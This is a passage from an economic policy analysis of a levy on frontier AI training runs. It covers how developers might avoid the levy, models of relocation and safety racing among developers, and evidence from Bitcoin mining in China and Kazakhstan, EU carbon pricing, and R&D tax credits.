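A developer could try to avoid the levy by exploiting gaps in the definition of a training run before considering a move to another country. The crudest method is to split a run into stages, each continuing from the previous stage's weights. If the levy started at 10^26 FLOP, the developer could train the illustrative model in six stages of about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP. No stage would reach the threshold, so the developer would owe nothing.

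Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare developers who split up training runs to avoid a levy to bank customers who split up large transactions to avoid reporting rules. They think regulators could catch this splitting because fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier runs, and those companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. For the proposed method to work, the companies would also have to check customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which they currently do only in part. The method would work less well for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which own data centers, because the company keeping the records would also be the one paying the levy.

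A simpler remedy is to add up all the stages that go into one model, as the EU already does.

Developers can also stay below a threshold by training a smaller model. Getting the illustrative run under 10^26 FLOP would mean cutting its compute by four fifths, which is a lot to sacrifice at the frontier to save $55 million in charges. But a model of any given ability needs less compute as methods improve. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that studies security policy, estimated that the compute needed for the same performance halved every eight to nine months. If that continued for five years, a model as good as the illustrative one would need less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The levy on it would be under $500,000 without a threshold and zero with either threshold that governments have used.

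Other methods reduce the compute in the charged run but keep much of the model's performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects published estimates of these reductions. The last column of the table applies the estimates to the illustrative run.

| Method | Saving in charged training compute | Levy left from the original $50 million |
|---|---|---|
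| Leaving out fine-tuning equal to 15% of earlier training | 13% | $43.5 million |
| Enlarging a smaller trained model | 20–76% | $12 million to $40 million |
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10 times less | $5 million |
| 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times less | $500,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million times more compute per answer, in mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times less | $5,000 to $50,000 |

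These savings would be hard to achieve in full. The experiments behind the second and third rows mostly used models far smaller than today's frontier models, and some are from before 2021.

The 15% in the first row is a cutoff that Pistillo and Villalobos propose. They would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds the cutoff. Under a scaling law from 2022, 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, which is about the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from work after initial training and from using more compute to produce answers. A levy on initial training alone could therefore lose revenue even if no developer tried to avoid it.

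In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The tenfold saving leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. If the law charges for every large training run, the developer pays the charge on the teacher even if it never releases it. If the duty applies only on release, the developer could avoid it by keeping the teacher private and selling a student that falls below the threshold.

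Distillation also lets a developer move only part of the work. Under a place-based levy, it could train the teacher in a country without one and the student at home, bringing only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, across the border. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for students, or covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold. Either rule could work for a testing duty, but a levy is harder to adapt because the government would have to tax operations that happened abroad or never happened.

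### Trading training for more compute per answer

The exchange rates in the last two rows of the table come from an analysis that Epoch AI published in July 2023. They show how much extra training can be replaced by extra inference, which is the use of a trained model to answer requests. For example, a model can use more inference compute to produce many candidate answers and choose the best. In a 2022 coding system, ten times as many attempts improved the results about as much as five times as much training. In a 2024 test, a thousand times as much inference compute replaced more than a hundredfold increase in training. These rates may no longer hold for newer models, which developers train specifically to reason at length before they answer.

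At these rates, shifting compute from training to inference would be a very expensive way to avoid a levy. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If every answer had needed 100 times as much compute, the bill would have been $238 billion. Cutting the compute for two illustrative training runs a hundredfold would save a developer about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in training costs rather than the levy. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that the shift would make economic sense. It could still be worthwhile for a model used only on a few hard problems, such as the developer's own research.

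### Which compute the law counts

Developers can also lower the bill by leaving some development costs out of a model's reported budget. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that became famous for a budget of about $6 million. That figure leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 partly learned. A 10% levy on the reported budget would have been about $600,000.

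Casper and colleagues compare guidance on what to count from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, with a draft from the European Commission. The Commission would count preparing data and training a teacher model, while the Forum would leave out the teacher model. They argue that both sets of guidance contain exclusions developers could exploit, including some for repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training. They would instead count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system.

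They make two main exceptions. One is for models and data that others have published for free. A developer could abuse this by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in the previous six months or so. The other is for work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data. Without this exception, a levy would make safety work more expensive. But developers would have a reason to label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check. Two of the three authors had fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and the third works there.

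Developers could also reduce what they owe by changing how they obtain training data. A developer charged per FLOP could buy more data written by people, which is expensive but uses no compute. One charged a percentage of total development cost could generate more data with a model, which is cheap but uses a great deal of compute. For rules that start at a threshold, Casper and colleagues recommend separate limits for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one triggers the rules. A levy could similarly be set at the higher of the two charges, although the tax authority would then have to audit both cost and compute.

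## What economic models predict about staying or moving

A developer that leaves a charging territory saves money every year, but it pays once to move and may earn less in the new place. Leaving is worthwhile if

annual saving ÷ discount rate > one-off moving cost + annual advantage lost ÷ discount rate

The annual saving is the difference in net burden between the two places, since the destination may have charges of its own. The discount rate is the yearly return the developer could earn on other investments. Dividing a permanent yearly sum by this rate gives its present value. The advantage lost is the location-specific advantage, the extra profit the developer earns in one place and would lose by moving, for example from local talent, power or capital.

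Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with four large runs a year, could avoid the whole $220 million annual cost by leaving. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth $2.2 billion today. The developer would leave if moving and the lost advantage together cost less than that.

The result depends on how long the charges last and how fast they grow. The saving would be worth $834 million if the developer expected the government to repeal the charges after five years, and $4.4 billion if the charges grew by 5% a year with the size of its training runs.

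### An existing cluster and the next one

A developer that abandoned a one-gigawatt data center, which costs about $38 billion, could sell it or rent it out, but a 6% loss on the price would cancel the $2.2 billion saving. Few developers would need to abandon a data center, though, because the same chips can train models and answer customers' requests. A developer with sites in two countries could train in the untaxed one and serve customers from the other, and moving would cost it almost nothing, but large sites abroad are scarce.

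A developer planning its next cluster has nothing to abandon. Suppose it would spend an extra $200 million on finding a foreign site, getting permits and hiring local staff. At 10%, that equals $20 million a year, so it would build abroad if the foreign site's disadvantages cost less than $200 million a year.

If a one-gigawatt site wears out in five years, it costs about $10.9 billion a year, including interest and running costs. The gain from moving would therefore disappear if the foreign site were 2% more expensive or opened ten weeks late, because each week of lost capacity costs about $210 million. A levy of this size could determine the choice between two otherwise nearly equal sites, but avoiding it could not make up for a slow grid connection.

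Uncertainty gives a developer another reason to stay for now. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) showed that a company facing a cost it cannot recover may do best to wait, even when acting now would be profitable on average. Suppose moving costs $1 billion and there is a 50% chance that the government will repeal the charges after a year. Leaving now would save $1.2 billion on average, for a net gain of $200 million. If the developer waits a year and leaves only if the charges survive, the expected gain is about $545 million. A new levy may therefore cause developers to pause investment well before any of them leave, as the head of eStruxture predicted in Alberta.

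### Average and marginal rates

*Taxes and the Location of Production* (Devereux and Griffith, 1998) distinguishes two decisions that a tax can affect. A company choosing between countries compares its total after-tax profit in each, so its choice depends on the average tax rate on the whole project. How much it then invests in the chosen country depends on the marginal rate, the tax on the last dollar invested, because the company expands until that dollar barely pays for itself.

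The theory concerns taxes on profit, but its logic also applies to compute levies. The table compares three levies on the illustrative run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and on a run ten times as large.

| Levy | Illustrative run | Run ten times as large | Levy on one more dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $50 million per run | $50 million (10%) | $50 million (1%) | None |
| 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP | $50 million (10%) | $500 million (10%) | 10 cents |
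| The same, with the first 4 × 10^26 FLOP free | $10 million (2%) | $460 million (9.2%) | 10 cents |

Once a developer has decided to do a training run, a flat levy gives it a reason to do the run elsewhere but not to make it smaller. A per-FLOP levy gives it a reason to do both.

Suppose the value of a run is proportional to the square root of its compute, and that the most profitable run without a levy costs $500 million. That run is worth $1 billion and earns $500 million in profit. Under the per-FLOP levy, the developer would cut the run's compute by 17%, pay $41 million and lose $45 million in profit. Under the flat levy, it would keep the run the same size and pay the full $50 million out of profit. The flat levy therefore raises more money but gives the developer a slightly stronger reason to leave.

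The free allowance in the last row lowers the average rate on the illustrative run from 10% to 2% without changing the marginal rate. A government could use one to weaken the incentive to move while keeping most of the incentive to economise on compute, but it would lose a lot of revenue.

Faivre and Cen warn that even a small tax change can cause a large response at a threshold. If the levy applied to a whole run once it passed 10^26 FLOP, crossing that threshold would cost $10 million at once. A developer just above the threshold would have a strong reason to shrink the run slightly, while one far above it would have no reason to make such a small cut.

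*Position* cites a 2016 study by Akcigit and colleagues for the claim that innovative firms move to countries with lower marginal tax rates. That study was about individual inventors and top personal income tax rates. For people who earn far above the top threshold, the marginal and average rates are almost the same, so the study is weak evidence about whether companies move in response to marginal or average rates.

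### Why a cluster can bear a higher charge

Companies in the same industry often earn more when they are close together, because they can share suppliers and hire from one another. Baldwin and Krugman (2004), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonisation*, modelled tax competition between a core country that has an industry cluster and a poorer country that wants it. A company that moved out of the core by itself would lose the benefits of the cluster, so the core can set a higher tax than its rival without losing companies. In the model, the core sets its tax first, just low enough that undercutting it would not be worthwhile for the other country.

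In a hypothetical example, five developers share a country, moving is free, and each developer earns an extra $100 million a year for every other developer nearby. Each gains $400 million a year from the cluster, so a charge of $220 million does not make any of them move.

If one developer left anyway, perhaps after a dispute with the government, the second would have three neighbors at home and one abroad. By leaving, it would lose $200 million in cluster benefits and save $220 million in charges. The third would have two neighbors in either place, so it would gain the full $220 million by leaving. The last two would gain even more. Repealing the charge afterwards would not bring them back, because the first to return would give up $400 million a year in cluster benefits.

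If a country in this position kept raising the charge, no companies would leave at first, and then the whole industry could go. The country would see no warning in its tax records, so evidence that a small levy has driven nobody out is a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

The theory fits AI researchers better than it fits training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their head offices in or near San Francisco, but their large data centers are scattered across several states and gain little from being near a rival's. A charge on head offices or research staff would therefore fall on the clustered activity. If a per-run levy depended on where the chips were, the San Francisco cluster would do little to protect the revenue, because engineers there could direct training runs on chips in another country.

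The cause of clustering also differs. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, firms cluster because trading goods is costly, and the core's advantage first grows and then shrinks as trade becomes cheaper. AI developers' clusters probably depend more on people changing jobs and exchanging ideas, which the model leaves out. Trade costs alone would create only a weak cluster of AI developers, because they can sell access to their systems across borders at almost no cost.

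### Bargaining with a handful of developers

Most tax models assume so many companies that none can influence the tax rate. A government with only five frontier developers may have to negotiate with them, because losing even one would matter.

Suppose a developer gains $400 million a year from staying, and the country gains $100 million from its presence in wages, other taxes and oversight. If they bargain as equals, they split the combined $500 million evenly. The developer pays a $150 million charge, which leaves each side with $250 million. A government that could set one rate for everyone and refuse to negotiate could charge nearly $400 million. But if the two sides bargained as equals and the government valued the developer's presence at $600 million, the government would pay the developer $100 million a year to stay.

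The government cannot observe the $400 million, and the developer has an incentive to understate it. Threatening to leave is easy, but the threat is more convincing when the developer already has land, power and permits elsewhere.

Bargaining power also depends on timing. Vernon (1971), in *Sovereignty at Bay*, described how mining companies could demand good terms before they invested but lost that leverage once they had put their money into a mine. Developers that build data centers are in a similar position, although the chips wear out in a few years and the developers must then decide again where to invest. A government that raised its charges too far after a cluster was built might collect more from that cluster but lose the developer's next investment.

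Developers can also get a lower charge without threatening to leave. Faivre and Cen note that AI companies are rich and technically sophisticated, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered. They expect companies to press for exemptions and narrow definitions. The levy could then remain in law but charge developers so little that they wouldn't need to move.

### Compute prices and safety among rivals

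Developers also race one another, and the price of compute may affect how careful they are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this effect. It is the closest available analysis of how a compute levy would affect safety, though it is about prices and subsidies.

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. These are its production functions:

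performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

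The developers compete for a prize with a value of 1. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its own performance divided by everyone's combined. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, d the cost of a disaster to each developer and r the price of compute, a developer's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

Each developer picks the two amounts of compute that maximise this payoff, given what its rivals are doing. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β.

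The reason becomes clear when a developer scales both inputs by the same factor, c. Performance changes by c^β. Safety gains c^α from the change in safety compute but changes by c^(−θβ) because of the change in performance. Overall it is multiplied by

c^(α − θβ)

A levy makes developers buy less compute, so c is below 1. Safety then improves only if the exponent is negative, which requires θβ > α, that is, θ > α/β.

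For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1, and a levy halves all compute. If θ = 1.5, the odds of safety rise by 19%, so a developer's chance of avoiding disaster goes from 90% to 91.5%. If θ = 0.5, the odds fall by 16% and the chance drops from 90% to 88.3%. A 10% levy would have a much smaller effect in either direction.

The scaling argument gives the intuition but is not a proof, because developers may also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values.

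Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, which would favour a levy. But they also cite, as an example of the opposite case, experiments in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew.

They assume the levy raises the price of both kinds of compute. If safety work were exempt, as Casper and colleagues suggest for compute accounting, a developer would cut performance compute and could leave its safety compute unchanged. In the production function above, that improves safety whenever θ is above zero, a much easier condition to meet.

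### When only some rivals pay

A levy in one country raises the price for developers there but not for rivals abroad. Jensen and colleagues study unequal prices mainly as subsidies to one developer. In their model, such a subsidy at first makes safety worse unless θ is low. If the subsidy is large enough, the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer spends heavily on safety. Conversely, raising one developer's price can improve safety when the trade-off is strong.

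The effect also depends on which developer pays. In one test of the model, one developer is twice as productive as its rival, and whichever gets the subsidy pays half price. With a moderately strong trade-off, subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising the laggard, because a wider gap reduces the pressure to cut corners. By the same logic, a levy on American developers could do harm by narrowing their lead over foreign rivals. But it would also make those American developers buy less compute, which helps when θ is high. The model does not show in general which effect is larger.

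Favouring the more careful developer does not always improve safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is easy while the other thinks it is very hard, subsidising the worried one is better. A levy that fell only on the worried one would be counterproductive. But when their views are closer, favouring the more careful developer can reduce safety, because the other cuts corners to keep up.

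Most importantly for location, the model does not let developers enter or leave the race, which Jensen and colleagues mention as a limitation and a subject for future work. Their result on safety therefore covers only the case where every developer stays and pays the levy. A developer that moved to an untaxed country would face the old compute price again, so any safety gain from the higher price would disappear.

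A simpler version of the contest, without disasters or safety spending, gives a rough idea of what a developer could gain by moving. Two identical developers compete each year for $16 billion in profit. Each spends $2 billion a year on compute, and performance rises with the square root of compute. If both have to pay a 10% levy, they buy less compute, but their chances of winning stay equal and each still spends $2 billion including the levy, so neither is worse off. If one moves to an untaxed country, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51.2%, which is worth about $190 million a year. The table assumes that moving costs the equivalent of $100 million a year.

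| Yearly profit of the first developer | Rival stays | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| First developer stays | $6.00 billion | $5.81 billion |
| First developer leaves | $6.09 billion | $5.90 billion |

Each of the two developers earns more by leaving, whatever the other does, but if both leave, each earns $100 million less than if both had stayed. Both would therefore benefit from a charge that neither could escape. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. If extra compute also created new customers, or if a third rival abroad had never paid the levy, the charge would leave both developers worse off.

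### Location in the models of 2026

No model of AI competition published in 2026 appears to let developers choose a country. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both race at full speed when the risk of disaster is low, but when the risk is high enough, this is no longer an equilibrium and restraint can be. The model includes no direct cost of development that a levy could raise.

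Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs in one domestic industry that each choose how much of their compute to put into capability research. In a scenario with three labs, each puts in 50% and the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, the figures fall to 11% and 53%. A developer that relocated to avoid a levy would still be racing, whereas the third lab does not exist in the two-lab case, so the drop does not show that a levy could reduce risk by driving a lab out. Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, which is a warning for any country whose rules cover only some developers.

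*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes the share of AI computing done offshore as an input and calculates how much tax revenue remains as that share varies. In the simulation, moving computing offshore reduces revenue from a place-based charge but not from a market-based one. This helps in choosing what to tax, but the simulation doesn't estimate how much computing would move.

### Compute as productive capital

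Some economists would object to a compute levy even if no developer could leave. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, classify compute as reproducible capital, like a factory machine. They rely on Diamond and Mirrlees's 1971 result that governments should generally avoid taxing the inputs companies use in production.

Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of compute or $105 of human labor. A 10% levy raises the cost of compute to $110, so the company chooses labor. The same job then uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on final consumption raises money without distorting that choice. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor taxing AI services when consumers buy them, and recommend that any compute tax exempt AI development, which is the activity a per-run levy is meant to charge. They see a larger role for compute taxes only in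 a distant economy where autonomous AI systems own most capital and use it for their own ends.

They would also tax rents, meaning returns above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. In their model, this does no damage because companies would invest anyway. But their model has only one economy. If a developer's high profits come from an AI model that it could have trained anywhere, a heavy tax on those profits could still drive it abroad. A country can safely tax only the part of the profit that depends on the developer being there.

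Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, replies that most countries tax capital in practice, and suggests that this makes the public see the economic system as more legitimate. He thinks this benefit may far outweigh the loss of efficiency. His argument supports taxing the owners of AI in general, but does not require a charge on each training run.

The strongest objection to leaving production inputs untaxed is that the argument for it assumes their prices already reflect the harm they cause society. If a training run creates risks for people who have no say in it, compute is priced too low, and a levy equal to the harm makes production more efficient. Korinek and Lockwood accept this principle, listing taxes on harmful side effects among the lessons of standard tax theory, but they say their paper covers taxation only as a way to raise revenue. They also allow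 that a compute tax could help steer companies away from technologies that replace workers, as long as labor still matters in the economy.

FLOP are a crude measure of harm. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a tax on each company's FLOP as one way to penalise inefficient computing, and FLOP track energy use fairly closely. They are a weaker guide to catastrophic risk, because two training runs of the same size can produce a harmless model and a dangerous one, and a levy would charge them equally.

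Relocation also lowers the levy that a government can justify on these grounds. Suppose each large run causes $50 million of expected harm to people around the world. If no run could move, the right levy would be $50 million. If six of every ten runs that the levy stopped at home took place abroad instead, it would prevent the harm of only four, and the right levy would be $20 million. If those six were also 50% more dangerous because nobody tested them there, the levy would prevent the harm of only one run in ten, and the right levy would be $5 million.

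## What other mobile industries did when they were charged

The economic models show when a developer should leave, but not how many would. The best evidence on that comes from industries that governments have already taxed, restricted or cut off. Bitcoin mining is the closest to AI because its main asset is also computing hardware. Factories, research laboratories and ordinary data centers are harder to move, and economists have studied them for much longer.

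### Where Bitcoin miners went after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to guess a number, and the winner receives new coins. The machines' chips can do nothing else, and an owner can ship the machines to wherever power is cheap. The industry measures its size by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes a map that is the main public record of where mining happens. The center estimates each country's share from location data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and split the rewards. A miner who connects through a foreign server can therefore appear to be in the wrong country.

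China's share of Bitcoin mining was falling well before the government banned mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had 75.5% of global hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% over the same period, so the ban does not explain all of the later growth in the United States.

China announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021 and banned it in June. According to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), global hashrate fell by 38% that month, and reported mining in mainland China dropped to almost nothing. Global hashrate reached its lowest point, 57 EH/s, on 27 June. By 21 December it had recovered to 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban.

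Country shares exaggerate how much equipment moved in the first few months. With China's 46% gone, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to about 31% even if no other country had added a single machine. Absolute hashrate is better evidence. In the United States, it rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Some of that growth came from new machines, and the data do not track individual ones, but the industry clearly rebuilt most of its capacity outside China in about six months.

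Not all of the mining left China, however. In September 2021 reported Chinese hashrate jumped from zero to 30 EH/s, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and think it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had been using foreign servers to disguise their location. In August the map had shown Ireland and Germany with more than 4% each, although neither country had a significant mining industry.

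Covert mining has continued in China. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates the country's share of global hashrate at 11.7% in early 2026, even after the authorities shut down about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang in December 2025. The figures are estimates, and Philpot works for a mining-services company. Miners can hide by spreading their machines over many small sites. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to hide, because a one-gigawatt data center is visible from space and needs its own power lines.

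### Kazakhstan's levy and its power shortage

Many of the cryptocurrency miners who left China moved to Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power and empty industrial buildings. On 24 June 2021, as they were arriving, Kazakhstan passed a levy of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour on electricity used for mining, according to Mondaq. It took effect in January 2022. This is the closest any government has come to imposing a compute levy on a mobile computing industry.

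The levy was small, at one tenge (about 0.21 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Mining Tax Hike Signed Into Law by President Tokayev* (2022) reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev later called the rate "negligible". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, a later survey of mining companies, found a median electricity price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, to which the levy would have added about 5%. Miners kept coming after the law passed, and Kazakh hashrate rose until it peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021.

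By then the country was running short of power. Its electricity use grew by 8% in 2021 instead of the usual 1–2%, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. Officials told Fortune (2021) that unregistered mines might be using twice as much electricity as registered ones. In September the energy ministry had proposed pausing new connections and limiting existing mines, in a statement published by the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2021).

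Registered miners were leaving Kazakhstan before they owed any levy. In December 2021 Alan Dorjiyev, the head of their trade association, told Kursiv (*Kazakhstan May Lose Its Leading Position in the Only High-Tech Industry Thriving*, 2021) that companies were moving to Russia because the grid could cut them off even if they followed every rule. Soon after, he told Forkast that about nine companies had started moving equipment in a single week. One of the companies leaving was BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines there from China the year before and now chose North America.

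Dorjiyev also claimed that about 30% of registered equipment had left. Nobody appears to have checked the figure, and his association had an interest in making the losses sound severe. Data Center Dynamics linked the departures to both the outages and a planned increase in the levy.

The grid operator then cut miners off completely from 24 to 31 January 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*. Miners expected to be reconnected, but most never were. The Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) reports that almost all the foreign miners left. There were also mass protests and an internet shutdown that winter. Later, about 100 mining businesses lost their tax breaks, and some received bills for past years.

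The government raised the levy in January 2023. PwC's *New package of amendments to the Tax Code* (2022) gives a range of 1 to 25 tenge per kilowatt-hour, with the lowest rate for miners who generate their own renewable power. For other miners, the levy is highest on the cheapest electricity. In the bands listed by Orbitax's *Kazakhstan Changing Fee for Digital Mining of Cryptocurrencies*, a miner paying 5 to 10 tenge for power owes another 10, which at least doubles the cost. The total of 15 to 20 tenge, or roughly 3.2 to 4.2 cents, is still below the median price in the Cambridge survey. A miner who could get that electricity would have had little reason to leave because of the levy.

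Tax receipts suggest that most registered mining had gone before the rate went up. ForkLog's *Kazakhstan’s miners paid $6.7 million in taxes for 2022* reports that miners paid 240 million tenge between January and late April 2023, before the first payment at the new rates was due. If that was the levy for the last quarter of 2022, at 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, those miners drew an average of about 110 megawatts, compared with more than 600 megawatts for registered mines in 2021. The comparison is rough because some miners may have paid late or not at all.

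| Event | Effect on mining | How well the cause can be isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in China, June 2021 | Reported hashrate fell to almost zero within weeks, but covert mining continued | Well, though false locations make the size uncertain |
| Levy of 1 tenge in Kazakhstan, passed June 2021 | Hashrate kept growing until October 2021 | Poorly after January 2022, because the shortage was much larger |
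| Power shortage and cut-off in Kazakhstan, late 2021 and 2022 | Almost all foreign miners left | Fairly well, despite the unrest and lost tax breaks |
| Levy of up to 25 tenge, January 2023 | Few registered miners were left to respond | Not at all |

In August 2026, the government introduced a scheme that lets participating miners buy the electricity they had lacked directly from producers at regulated prices, Valiyeva reports in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*. In return, they give the state 10% of the coins they mine, after deducting the cost of electricity. It is too early to say how many companies will join.

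### Why AI developers are less mobile than miners

In Kazakhstan, local companies often built the sites and foreign customers owned the machines inside. When the power went off, the customers could take their machines away, but the local companies were left with empty halls and rusting racks. One company had cut its staff from 70 to 30 by October 2022 and was dismantling its mines. AI is similarly divided between developers that rent computing capacity and companies that own the buildings. If a levy drove the developers away, the owners could bear most of the loss.

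However, miners care far more than AI developers about the price of power. Electricity makes up over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, which exclude the purchase of machines. At 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt AI site running at full load would spend about $394 million a year on electricity, less than 4% of its $10.9 billion annual cost including chips and buildings. An AI developer would pay much more for power to get a site that opened sooner.

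A mining operation can also be split up without losing output, because ten thousand machines make as many guesses spread across ten countries as they do in one building. A miner can operate from a shipping container next to a power plant. AI developers, by contrast, still prefer to concentrate a training run at one or two very large sites, which are scarce outside the United States.

### Heavy industry under a carbon price

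Since 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has required power stations and large factories to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can buy and sell allowances, so emissions have a price. Because the charge depends on where a plant is located, governments worried from the start that steel, cement and chemical companies would move production elsewhere. They gave the most exposed industries many of their allowances for free.

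Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence in trade data that the EU's emissions trading system caused leakage. If European factories were losing business to foreign ones, Europe should have started importing more goods whose production emits a lot of carbon. They tested for this with data from 2004 to 2011 and four measures of how strict the policy was.

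A company might also move production between its own factories. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) compared 261 multinationals covered by the ETS with 861 that were not, from 2007 to 2014. For each company, the researchers calculated the share of its worldwide emissions that came from Europe. If the ETS had pushed production abroad, that share should have fallen faster in the companies it covered. They found no sign that emissions had moved, and ruled out that more than 14 of every 100 tonnes cut in Europe had reappeared elsewhere in the same company.

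The companies in the ETS cut emissions outside Europe too. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that a company may also use cleaner technology developed for its European plants in its other plants. Their method cannot detect a European company losing sales to a foreign rival, though such losses should appear in the trade data used in the earlier study.

Other studies did find some movement. Koch and Basse Mama, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that the ETS led German multinationals to invest more abroad. Most of the increase came from a few companies that could move more easily because they had relatively little heavy equipment. In Italy, Borghesi and colleagues found only a small increase in new foreign subsidiaries but a larger rise in production at foreign subsidiaries. These results fit the distinction between an existing cluster and a new one, because companies that already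 run a foreign plant can shift work to it without paying to build another.

*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of leakage. It followed more than 1,500 multinationals and almost 16,000 of their African subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019. Few of the subsidiaries report emissions, so the study used maps of emissions around each site. A company was more exposed to European carbon prices if more of its European assets were in countries where those prices rose. When exposure increased by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), emissions around its African sites rose by just over 2%.

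Comparing France and Germany gives a simpler test, because France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. Afterwards, emissions around the African subsidiaries of French companies grew about 2.4% more than emissions around German-owned ones. Känzig and colleagues also found signs that the affected multinationals cut investment and jobs in their European home countries, while their worldwide investment did not change. The companies did not seem to move to European countries with lower carbon prices, perhaps because they expected those prices to rise.

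The findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes in Europe and 5 in Africa, and a carbon price makes it cut 1 tonne in Europe. A 2% increase in Africa is 0.1 tonnes, so leakage to Africa is 10% of the European cut, within the limit that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues set. But the companies they studied reported their own emissions, and most were large and publicly traded, so the study may have missed leakage elsewhere.

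Companies may also exaggerate their plans to leave. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, those in the ETS were more likely to say that future carbon prices might make them shrink their European operations, by up to 10%. A later study of French manufacturers found that those in the ETS cut emissions by 8–12% without reducing employment. The studies cover different companies and prices, so they don't prove that the surveyed manufacturers were bluffing, but a government considering a compute levy should not treat a developer's stated plans as a forecast.

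Most of this evidence comes from a period of low carbon prices. Allowances cost less than €10 in about half of the years Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, and they draw conclusions only about modest price differences. Cement is also expensive to transport, which protects a European plant from distant competitors, whereas a model trained abroad costs almost nothing to send home over a network.

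### Research budgets, scientists and foreign investment

Charges on developers could also affect where they do research. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) studied tax credits for research and development (R&D) in US states from 1981 to 2004. States introduced credits at different times and rates, so Wilson could compare how R&D spending changed with its cost. In the long run, a 1% fall in the cost of R&D in one state raised spending there by about 2.5%. A 1% fall in the cost in competing states reduced spending in that state by about the same amount.

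The states were therefore mostly taking research from one another, and the national total barely changed. This suggests that R&D budgets can be highly mobile between neighboring states with the same laws and language. Moving research to another country is harder. Spending can also move without people, since a company with laboratories in two states can start its next project in the cheaper one.

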